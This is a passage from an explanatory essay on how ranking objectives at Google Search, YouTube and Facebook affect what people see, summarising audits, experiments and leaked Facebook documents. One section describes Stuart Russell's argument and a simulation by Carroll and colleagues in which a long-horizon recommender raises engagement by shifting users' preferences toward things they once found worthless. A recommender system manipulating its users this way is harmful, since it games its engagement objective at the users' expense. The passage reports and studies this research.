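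Robertson and colleagues gave each news site a score from −1 to 1, based on who had shared it on Twitter. A site shared only by Democrats scores −1 and a site shared only by Republicans scores 1. For results pages, they gave more weight to sites near the top. They then calculated the partisan gap, which is the average score for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats. They also counted news from sites that researchers or NewsGuard, a rating organisation, had classed as unreliable. These are the figures from the 2022 version, which had slightly larger samples:

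| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Opened from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The gap in what Google showed was less than a third of the gap in what people read across the web. In 2020, the gap in Google's results was about as wide as the difference in score between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in overall reading was close to the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. Unreliable news was also rarest in the search results, even though the first row counts every results page with at least one unreliable site, which gives Google a larger share than counting links would. A few people read most of this news. In 2020, 7% of participants opened 90% of the unreliable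 pages reached from Google. Tech Policy Press quotes the researchers' conclusion that Google contributes little to this reading compared with direct visits to favourite sites and links from elsewhere.

The small differences in what people saw were partly due to how they worded their queries. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for query wording. Even after accounting for wording, strong Republicans opened results that were more right-leaning than those independents opened, by 0.09 points in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats showed no such difference from independents.

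This is good evidence against the "filter bubble", the idea that a search engine learns each person's politics and shows them more of the same. If Google had shown each partisan the news they were most likely to click, the gap between partisans in what they were shown should have been closer to the gap in what they opened. Some people clearly want partisan news, and on Google they got it mainly by choosing it themselves.

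But the partisan gap compares users with one another, so it can't detect what is missing for everyone. The non-personalised engine in the five-slot example would have a gap of zero because it shows every user five items for view A, even though the other two views are absent. The study also scores whole sites rather than articles, so it would record no gap if searches for "Trump won" and "Biden won" brought up different stories from the same newspapers. It covers only news sites on the first page of results on desktop computers.

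Researchers also disagree about who is responsible for one-sided results, and more data would not settle this. Robertson and colleagues treat the query as the user's choice, so they do not blame the algorithm for differences that come from the query. Leung and Urminsky think the engine's designers chose to take slanted queries literally when they could have broadened them. Both descriptions fit a person who types "nuclear energy is bad" and gets ten pages that support that view.

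### Can the order of results change votes?

The psychologist Robert Epstein, working with the same Ronald Robertson, tested what would happen if a search engine did favour one side. In experiments first published in 2015, they gave undecided voters a mock search engine that placed results favouring one candidate near the top. According to their summary in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016), biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that people did not notice it.

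In an experiment just before voting began in India's 2014 general election, 2,150 undecided registered voters each saw search results favouring Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported in a sceptical commentary that participants became about 12% more likely to prefer the candidate their results favoured, and that 99.3% were unaware of the manipulation.

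Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design on subjects other than elections, with 1,137 people in the United States. The topics were whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic could take part. They read a short paragraph for each side, gave their opinions, and then spent up to 15 minutes with the mock engine. Everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, on five pages of results, but the order differed by group. One group saw the pages ranked from most to least favourable, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

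Epstein and Li report increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the number of people choosing the favoured view. These percentages are relative to the number who chose it before the search. On artificial intelligence, 124 of the 246 people in the two biased groups chose the favoured view before the search and 155 afterwards. That is a 25% increase, but the view's share of the groups rose from 50% to 63%, or about 13 percentage points. Results against artificial intelligence moved people by 1.6 points on a scale from −5 to 5, while results favouring it moved them by only 0.37.

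A change of 13 points from the order of results alone is still large. The main doubt is whether it would carry over to a real election. The study selected people who were easy to persuade, gave them one source of information, and asked for their opinion immediately afterwards. Voters in a campaign also hear from friends, television and the candidates, and they have weeks to forget a web page. The search results were also extreme, since the first page listed only the pages most favourable to one side. About 38% of the people in the biased groups for the first topic noticed the bias, but noticing it may not protect people. In an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted even further than the rest.

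Epstein has answers to some of these objections. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper, argues that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can produce increasingly large shifts, so a single session may understate the effect of months of searching. Epstein and Li add that one side of a campaign can answer the other's advertisements, but nobody can counter a search engine that handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China in the same way.

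The experiments could only show what a biased order would do, since the researchers created the bias themselves. The *Nature* study does not settle whether Google's real results are biased, because a bias that was the same for everyone would leave the gap between parties unchanged. Most of the news sites Google showed had scores slightly to the left of zero. Robertson and colleagues warn against reading this as a left-leaning bias, since zero on their scale only means that Democrats and Republicans shared a site equally. Epstein wants permanent systems that record the results people see, which otherwise disappear. His Senate testimony, *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), also reprints a 2019 article calling for Google to make its index public, which would go well beyond the data the District Court has ordered Google to share.

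### When fewer sites get more readers

In the five-slot example, the view with the most supporters filled the page. Ranking by popularity can do the opposite in Germano and Sobbrio's model. An A supporter in the example clicked each A item with the same probability however many there were. In the model, each reader opens only one site, so the readers of a position split among all the sites that report it. A position with many supporters and many sites can then get fewer clicks per site than one with few supporters and a single site.

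The model has M websites, each of which gives one of two answers to a question such as whether to vaccinate a child. Readers arrive one after another. Each has a hunch about the answer, correct with probability p, and an impression of what most sites say. A site is worth γ (a number from 0 to 1) to the reader if it matches only the hunch, 1 − γ if it matches only the majority, 1 if it matches both and 0 if it matches neither. The model divides this value by the number of sites giving the same answer and multiplies it by the site's current ranking score. The reader's chance of opening a site is that site's share of the total across all sites. After each visit, the search engine moves the scores slightly towards that reader's click probabilities, so sites that attract readers become easier to find.

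Suppose that a single site gives the false answer and that readers can tell which answer most sites give. Unless γ is very small, the share of readers who eventually visit the false site is

1 − γp(M − 1) / (γM − 1).

With 21 sites, hunches that are right 55% of the time and γ = 0.5, the false site gets 42% of visits and ranks first. If the order were random, the same readers would visit it 22.5% of the time. That is still more than any other site would get, because the remaining 77.5% of visits would be spread over 20 sites, at less than 4% each. The false site therefore rises in the ranking, and more of the readers who were torn between their hunch and the majority then visit it because of its higher position.

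In the same equations, false sites attract fewer readers in total when there are more of them. Three false sites out of 21 attract 34% of readers, while five attract 20%, which is less than they would get in random order. Germano and Sobbrio call this the "advantage of the fewer". Making websites more accurate can therefore lower the share of readers who reach a correct one, because the remaining errors are concentrated on fewer sites.

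*The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) found the same effect in a simpler model with an ordinary ranked list, where moving up one place multiplies a site's chance of a click by a fixed factor. With 20 news sources, the left-leaning ones can attract more clicks in total when there are 3 of them than when there are 17. Readers with no preference strengthen the effect because they click according to rank. In simulations with 100 users, the effect persisted even when users who preferred the larger group of sources outnumbered those who preferred the smaller group by seven to one.

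A correct minority could benefit in the same way. If view C in the five-slot example were correct and only one site reported it, all of C's supporters would go to that site, and their clicks could move it up the ranking. The majority still has an advantage in the model, since many readers want to know what most sites say, and the false site could never attract more than the 45% of readers whose hunch is wrong. Germano and Sobbrio also found that ranking by popularity leads more readers to correct sites than random order does, as long as readers' own information is good enough and their preference for agreement is not too strong.

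Google's ranking depends on much more than popularity, and real users can search more than once. The readers in the model never ask why a site ranks first, and Germano and Sobbrio think more sophisticated readers might well learn the truth. New sites could copy the false answer and divide its traffic, though they expect reputable publishers not to do this and newcomers to start too far down the list to attract many readers. The model shows that the advantage is possible, but measuring its size on a real engine would require click logs that companies rarely release.

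It also shows why it is hard to divide the blame between users and the ranking. The false site's share falls from 42% to 22.5% without the popularity ranking, and it would fall to zero if readers ignored their hunches and followed the majority. Someone who saw only the clicks would attribute the whole 42% to what readers wanted.

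## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

A web search starts from a user's query, whereas YouTube also suggests videos without one, on its homepage and in the "Up next" panel. YouTube reports that these recommendations bring in more viewing than either searches or channel subscriptions. The company has made two large changes to its ranking objective. It said the first was meant to get rid of misleading thumbnails and the second to get rid of viewing that people regretted. It dealt with the quality of information as a separate problem, outside the general objective.

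### Why YouTube gave up ranking by clicks

In 2008 YouTube showed everyone much the same list of popular videos, and few people watched them. It then began to suggest videos that people with similar habits had watched, and designed its suggestions to produce as many views as possible. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow illustrates the problem with the example of a tennis fan in 2011 who looks for footage of a Wimbledon match and clicks a video whose thumbnail suggests it shows the match. The video instead shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match, as does the next one, but YouTube counted each click as a view.

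In 2012 YouTube announced that it would favour videos that people went on to watch. The new goal was to lengthen the whole visit, including the videos a person would watch after the next one. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March and later extended the change to its search results. Views fell by 20% immediately, according to Goodrow. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube said total viewing time had risen at once, but Softpedia said it had fallen.

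YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also had a commercial reason to favor watch time, since households were spending several hours a day on television and YouTube wanted more of those hours.

### How watch time changes the score

A few years later, Google engineers Covington and Adams (2016) described the resulting system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. One neural network selects candidate videos using a person's viewing and search history, location and demographic details. Another ranks those candidates using hundreds of features that describe the video and the person's relation to it. The engineers did not score by clicks because doing so "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete" (quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016).

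The score estimates expected watch time, which is the probability of a click multiplied by how long people watch after clicking. The engineers produced it by changing the weights in logistic regression, an ordinary method for predicting clicks. The training data record each time YouTube showed someone a video and whether the person clicked. Normally each showing counts once, and the model estimates the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks. YouTube instead weighted each click by the number of seconds the person watched and still counted each non-click once, so the odds became total seconds watched divided by non-clicks. Because most showings don't lead to a click, there are almost as many non-clicks as showings, and the result is close to the average watch time per showing.

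Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a misleading thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but people leave after 20 seconds on average. The other has an honest thumbnail and gets 40 clicks, and people stay for six minutes.

| | Click probability | Average time after a click | Weighted odds | True seconds per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video | 10% | 20 seconds | 2,000 / 900 = 2.2 | 2.0 |
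| Honest video | 4% | 360 seconds | 14,400 / 960 = 15.0 | 14.4 |

The misleading video ranks first by clicks, but the honest one ranks far ahead by watch time. Weighted logistic regression, the shortcut for estimating watch time, is accurate only when clicks are rare. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tests it on simulated data in which people click half the time, and the estimate is twice the true value.

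Watch time could help comprehensiveness a little, because a thorough half-hour lecture has a better chance against a short, catchy clip than when only clicks counted. But the model still scores each video independently, so gaps in the list don't affect the ranking. In the five-slot example, if supporters of all three views watch for equally long, the order is the same as under clicks and view A fills the page. C videos would outrank A videos only if C's supporters watched more than six times as long as A's. Then C would fill all five slots, provided there were enough C videos.

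### Asking viewers what they valued

Goodrow concedes that people can also watch for a long time and regret it. YouTube therefore surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer a survey, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and staff check its predictions against survey answers left out of its training data. YouTube also uses likes, dislikes and shares to estimate satisfaction.

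YouTube still gave this account in 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that clicks and watch time remain important, but that surveys and other feedback help the company learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". Mozilla, the foundation behind Firefox, doubts that YouTube's priorities changed much. It cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers as evidence that YouTube still puts engagement first. YouTube doesn't publish the weights it gives these signals, so outsiders can't settle the question.

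A star rating is a stated preference, a record of what viewers say they value, and using it may well reduce the number of videos that people sit through and resent. But each survey covers a single video, so a five-star answer, like a click, can't reveal a missing viewpoint.

### Separate rules for news and health

According to Goodrow's essay, clicks, watch time, surveys and likes work well for music and entertainment but are not enough for news and information. Viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend it. YouTube therefore adds a second set of scores for those topics.

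Human evaluators, following published guidelines, judge how authoritative a video is. They consider what expertise the subject requires, the reputation of the speaker and the channel, and whether the video delivers what it promises. On health, YouTube also consults doctors. A separate assessment identifies "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the platform's rules, for instance by spreading harmful misinformation. Models trained on these judgements score every video on the site. YouTube promotes news and information videos more if they have higher authority scores, and it demotes borderline videos on any subject. It also places information panels, short texts with links to outside sources, next to videos on some subjects that attract misinformation.

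These scores can override the engagement signals. Tubefilter (2021) quotes Goodrow as saying that satisfaction is the most important thing for the system "after responsibility". YouTube thereby concedes that it cannot rely on its general objective to supply accurate information, even when that objective includes surveys.

YouTube says its 2019 demotion of borderline videos led Americans to spend 70% less time watching the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Demoting videos may not reduce engagement much. After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time over two and a half months was 0.5% higher than without the limits. Goodrow also disputes that borderline videos are especially engaging. People upload far more videos saying the Earth is flat than saying it is round, but the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average.

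The authority score improves accuracy more directly than balance. The evaluators judge individual videos or channels, so five reputable videos can all take the same position. The score also cannot determine how much space each side should get in a dispute that is partly about values, such as the right level of a minimum wage.

### Can a system gain by changing its users?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system maximising clicks over a long period can also get more clicks by changing its users' tastes, so that their choices become easier to predict. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as today's recommendations affect what people want tomorrow and some kinds of user click more than others.

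Suppose a viewer with broad tastes clicks 30% of the videos a system shows, while a viewer with one strong interest clicks 60%. The system can turn the first kind of viewer into the second by showing less appealing videos for three visits, during which the viewer clicks 20%. Over ten visits of ten videos each, a viewer whose tastes stay broad clicks 30 videos. A viewer whose tastes are narrowed clicks 6 in the first three visits and 42 in the other seven, for a total of 48. A system that maximised only the next click would never show the less appealing videos, but one that maximised total clicks might learn to, if it could try long sequences and observe the results.

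Russell and three colleagues formalised this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022). Their model represents a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers that gives every item a value. In the model, users choose from a short list, tend to pick items they value highly, and then shift their preferences partly towards what they expect the system to offer. The researchers simulated users who started with similar tastes, and made them choose less randomly when their tastes were in certain regions, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

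The researchers compared a "myopic" recommender, which considers only the next choice, with one trained by reinforcement learning (a trial-and-error method) to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. They then scored the items people chose against three sets of preferences: those people had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained a third recommender to do well on all three measures.

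| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole sequence, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' preferences toward things they would previously have found worthless. This problem did not show up in its engagement score. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Penalising the shifts reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, leaving it only 8% below the myopic one's.

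The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on it. They write that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. YouTube meets some of the conditions, since its 2012 goal covered successive views and they name it among the companies that have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations. Users' later reports would give little reason to fault a feed that had shifted their preferences in this way, because they would by then be satisfied.

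### What audits of political recommendations found

Most researchers have tested a narrower claim, that YouTube leads people to increasingly extreme political videos. Russell's argument doesn't require this, because a person can become more predictable by watching only football. But extreme tastes are one possible result, and political slant is easier to measure than predictability.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that pose as users. Each watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political groups ranging from very left to very right. The researchers scored each video by the politics of the Twitter users who shared it. For the very-left puppets, the first video on the homepage was left or very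 left 77% of the time and right or very right 16% of the time. For the very-right puppets, it was from their own side 82% of the time and from the other side 8%. Viewers with a partisan history therefore see mostly videos from their own side, but also some from the other.

The puppets then followed the "Up next" suggestions for 20 videos. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average slant of the like-minded videos shown to the very-right group moved from 0.77 to 0.79, and for the very-left group from −0.75 to −0.79. These changes are too small to support the idea of a slide into extremism. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but their share grew as the puppets followed more suggestions, and 32% of all puppets encountered at least one such channel.

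Unlike sock-puppet tests, which show what the system offers an invented viewer, studies of browsing panels record what real people watch, and their findings point more to viewers' own choices. A panel study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, described in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found that people often reached political videos through links on other sites and did not watch more radical material as a session went on. Chen and colleagues, using a browser plugin, found that viewing of extremist channels was rare and that most people who watched them had already subscribed.

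Neither method shows what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, and gave each history to four automated accounts. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed the recommendations, with one choosing the top "Up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

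The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in a viewer's history. It was widest for homepage recommendations and narrowest for random sidebar videos, and it did not change as the accounts kept following recommendations. Far-left histories gave similar results. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Within about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had nearly disappeared from the sidebar, but a few remained on the homepage after 90 videos.

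This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommendations do not, on average, move today's partisans further toward the extremes. It covers desktop viewing after the 2019 changes, so it cannot show whether earlier complaints were justified. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of earlier studies, concluded that the recommendations could lead people to problematic videos.

The comparison also credits viewers with preferences that earlier recommendations may have helped form, since each history came from someone who had already used YouTube. Carroll and colleagues are concerned with this possibility, and 60 videos' worth of suggestions cannot rule it out. A less partisan list of recommendations is also not necessarily more complete. The study scored channels of all kinds, so an account that moved from far-right commentary to cooking would look more moderate without having been shown any other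 political view.

### When the subject disappears

On Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, recommendations seem to move away from the subject of the starting video. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) started automated sessions from videos about Taiwan's 2024 election, the South China Sea dispute and a range of general topics. Each session began with no viewing history and scrolled through 50 recommendations. The sessions collected 685,842 videos in total, and a language model labelled their subjects. For the two political topics, relevance to the starting video fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, and most of what followed was entertainment. Watching for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute made no real difference.

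Someone who starts with one claimant's case in the South China Sea is therefore unlikely to see the others by scrolling on. A measure of political slant would miss this gap in what they see. A real user with a history of watching politics might be shown more political videos, but the sessions couldn't test this. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) finds that recommendations in both formats move towards videos with more engagement, but much more sharply on Shorts.

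### The News section during a French election

YouTube's separate treatment of information should matter most in its News section. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) examined the French version of the section from January 17 to April 10, 2022, the day of the presidential election's first round. Their bots ran about 12,000 sessions, each starting with no history and a random video from the section. Autoplay then chose four more videos. In all, the researchers collected 1.31 million recommendations.

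Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of television, radio, press and online news outlets fell by 29%, while those of creators and politicians who publish directly on YouTube rose by 27.5%. The press lost the most, falling from 24,000 recommendations to 8,000. By Figeac and colleagues' own counts, established journalism still had about 70% of the recommendations they could classify at the fifth step, down from 80% at the first, although they describe it as marginalised.

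The paper reports 444,116 recommendations of far-left politicians' own channels, 150,927 of far-right politicians' channels, and fewer than 1,500 for the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined. These totals don't fit the rest of the paper, since the far-left figure alone exceeds the roughly 300,000 recommendations reported for all creators native to YouTube. The paper's regressions use much smaller numbers, about 88,000 and 15,000 for the two extremes, but the extremes still make up 99% of the recommendations with a party leaning.

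That is very far from equal space for the parties, though the ranking may not be the main cause. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the researchers place on the far left, was among the prominent politicians publishing on YouTube, and only two centrist channels appeared among the 1,000 most recommended sources. An interview with a centrist on a television channel would count as television. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of the supply of videos. Separating them would require comparing the recommendations with everything each party had uploaded.

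### Do one-sided recommendations change opinions?

Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and used it to run four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations after each video, up to five videos in total. The recommendations were either split evenly between the two sides or weighted so that three of the four took the same side as the video just watched. In the fourth, people watched a set sequence of videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme.

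The slanted lists changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed. They had no detectable effect on policy opinions, trust in the media or affective polarization. The opening video did shift some moderates' opinions, so the measures were able to detect a change.

These sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people. Testing the preference-shift argument would require records of what YouTube recommended to the same people over a long period, ideally with the recommendations varied at random. YouTube could run such a test, but outsiders would find it difficult. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that YouTube no longer offers the necessary access through the data service that many earlier audits depended on.

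## Facebook: the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" and the 2020 election experiments

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts under a new objective, "meaningful social interactions". The public knows an unusual amount about this objective because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed many internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Facebook had used the objective for more than two years by the 2020 US presidential election, when academics randomly varied people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both. The documents mostly concern what publishers and politicians chose to post, while the experiments measured what users saw and what they believed afterwards.

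### What Facebook set out to predict

Facebook's News Feed already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced that the feed would also "predict which posts you might want to interact with your friends about" and move those up. His examples were a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Posts from friends and family would also take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Pages whose posts people rarely commented on could lose the most reach.

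The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions". Fortune (2018) quoted the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that product teams had worked on "helping you find relevant content" and would now help people interact. Relevance is a loose goal, but it concerns what a post contains, whereas interaction depends only on how people respond.

Zuckerberg said the change was meant to improve users' well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with one another, and he expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on the leaked documents, reported a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared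 that users might eventually leave.

### One point for a like, thirty for a comment

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article on the same documents, that the team had little more than a month to decide how much each interaction should count. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write.

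In the resulting metric, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment was significant if it had about five words or more. Staff could multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

With these weights, a 1% chance of a significant comment added as much to a post's score as a 30% chance of a like, before any multiplier. A five-word insult earned as many points as a thoughtful answer. Facebook's real scores also used many other signals, including some that lowered a post's score.

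The surveys asked people about feedback, so the weights reflected which kinds people liked to receive and which kept them posting. The weights were not designed to measure what a reader gained from a post. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that Facebook did not appear to have asked people about the content of posts.

### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the kind of content that was succeeding on the platform. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

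BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year, so Peretti had reason to dislike the change. But Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's own data scientists agreed it had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. An internal study in November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, and a provocative story may attract both clicks and angry comments. The researcher still expected some publishers to act on it, at the expense of their readers' well-being.

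In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in Europe had told them they had adapted to the new ranking. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Stars and Stripes (2021), in a report from *The Washington Post*, adds that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to ones that did better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

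These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their attacks. But they were admitting to conduct that reflects badly on them, and parties in several countries described the same incentive. A research firm also found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43%, but this is harder to interpret because the firm measured them over the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, when people would have been angry anyway.

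Some outside researchers found patterns that fit the complaints. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* cites data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on abortion, religion and guns had gained and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports on a study of local US party groups, which found that Republican groups' engagement rose sharply although Democratic groups posted more.

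*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) tracked Americans' engagement with 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. The researchers found two major shifts, which they connect with two updates to the News Feed. Both times, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with widened, and the average quality of the sites fell. Engagement rose in the first shift and fell in the second, so lower quality did not always come with more engagement. The timing suggests that ranking played a part, but a study of national trends can't rule out political events as the cause.

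The change also did some good. Facebook's researchers found that people trusted posts from close friends and relatives more and considered them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. The leaked documents conflict on whether time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, or rose. But in surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Metz reports that by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that the metric no longer worked to bring people back more often.

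### Lowering the weights

Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed stronger feeling. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reconstructed for *The Washington Post* how the company later changed this:

| | Like | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
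| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post*'s headline made it seem as if Facebook had singled out anger, when all the new emojis got the same extra weight. Anger was also the least used of them, and people clicked "love" about 26 times as often. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts against vaccines, so the extra weight on anger particularly boosted those kinds of posts.

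Staff proposed lower weights for particular emojis in 2019, but managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. After Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, company researchers found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Some of the improvement may have come from other corrections in the same package, such as no longer counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes.

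High scores also weakened Facebook's separate efforts against harmful posts. When its software classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high would still be at the top of the feed after the cut.

The change most relevant to public information came in the spring of 2020, when Facebook reduced the extra credit its ranking gave civic and health posts for predicted activity further down a chain of reshares. A post earned this credit if the software predicted that people further down the chain would share or comment on it. It could therefore rank high for someone unlikely to react to it, because that person might pass it on to others who would. In early tests, reducing the credit for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content.

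Facebook's internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes the effect on misinformation as proven but does not give its size. Staff wanted to test removing the credit for all subjects in most of the countries where they feared violence, partly because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there, so a rule limited to civic posts would have missed them too. They also proposed to test slowing down posts that were moving quickly from one reshare to the next, and demoting posts that had already passed through a chain of two or more reshares. None of the three measures requires anyone to judge whether a post is true.

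Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed the wider change to Zuckerberg. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. The metric, which had begun as a proxy for well-being, was now a reason to reject a change meant to reduce false and divisive content.

### Meta's reply

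In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, replied to the newspaper's series on the leaked documents. He rejected the charge that Facebook ignores its own research when the findings are inconvenient, and accused the newspaper of picking quotations that made complex questions look simple. A proposed fix can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, so rejecting it doesn't show that managers ignored the research. Clegg added that it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research.

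Clegg's point is fair, since many internal memos record one employee's opinion, but he did not dispute the point values or the accounts from political parties. Other Facebook staff gave more specific answers. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any ranking objective, which is why the company employs a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 change was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares.

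### A chronological feed for three months

The 2020 experiments could test some of the larger claims about Facebook's effects on its users. Seventeen academics designed them with Meta's researchers. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academic authors had the final say over what they published.

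*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment most relevant to ranking. The sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From late September to late December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed, while the rest kept the default ranking.

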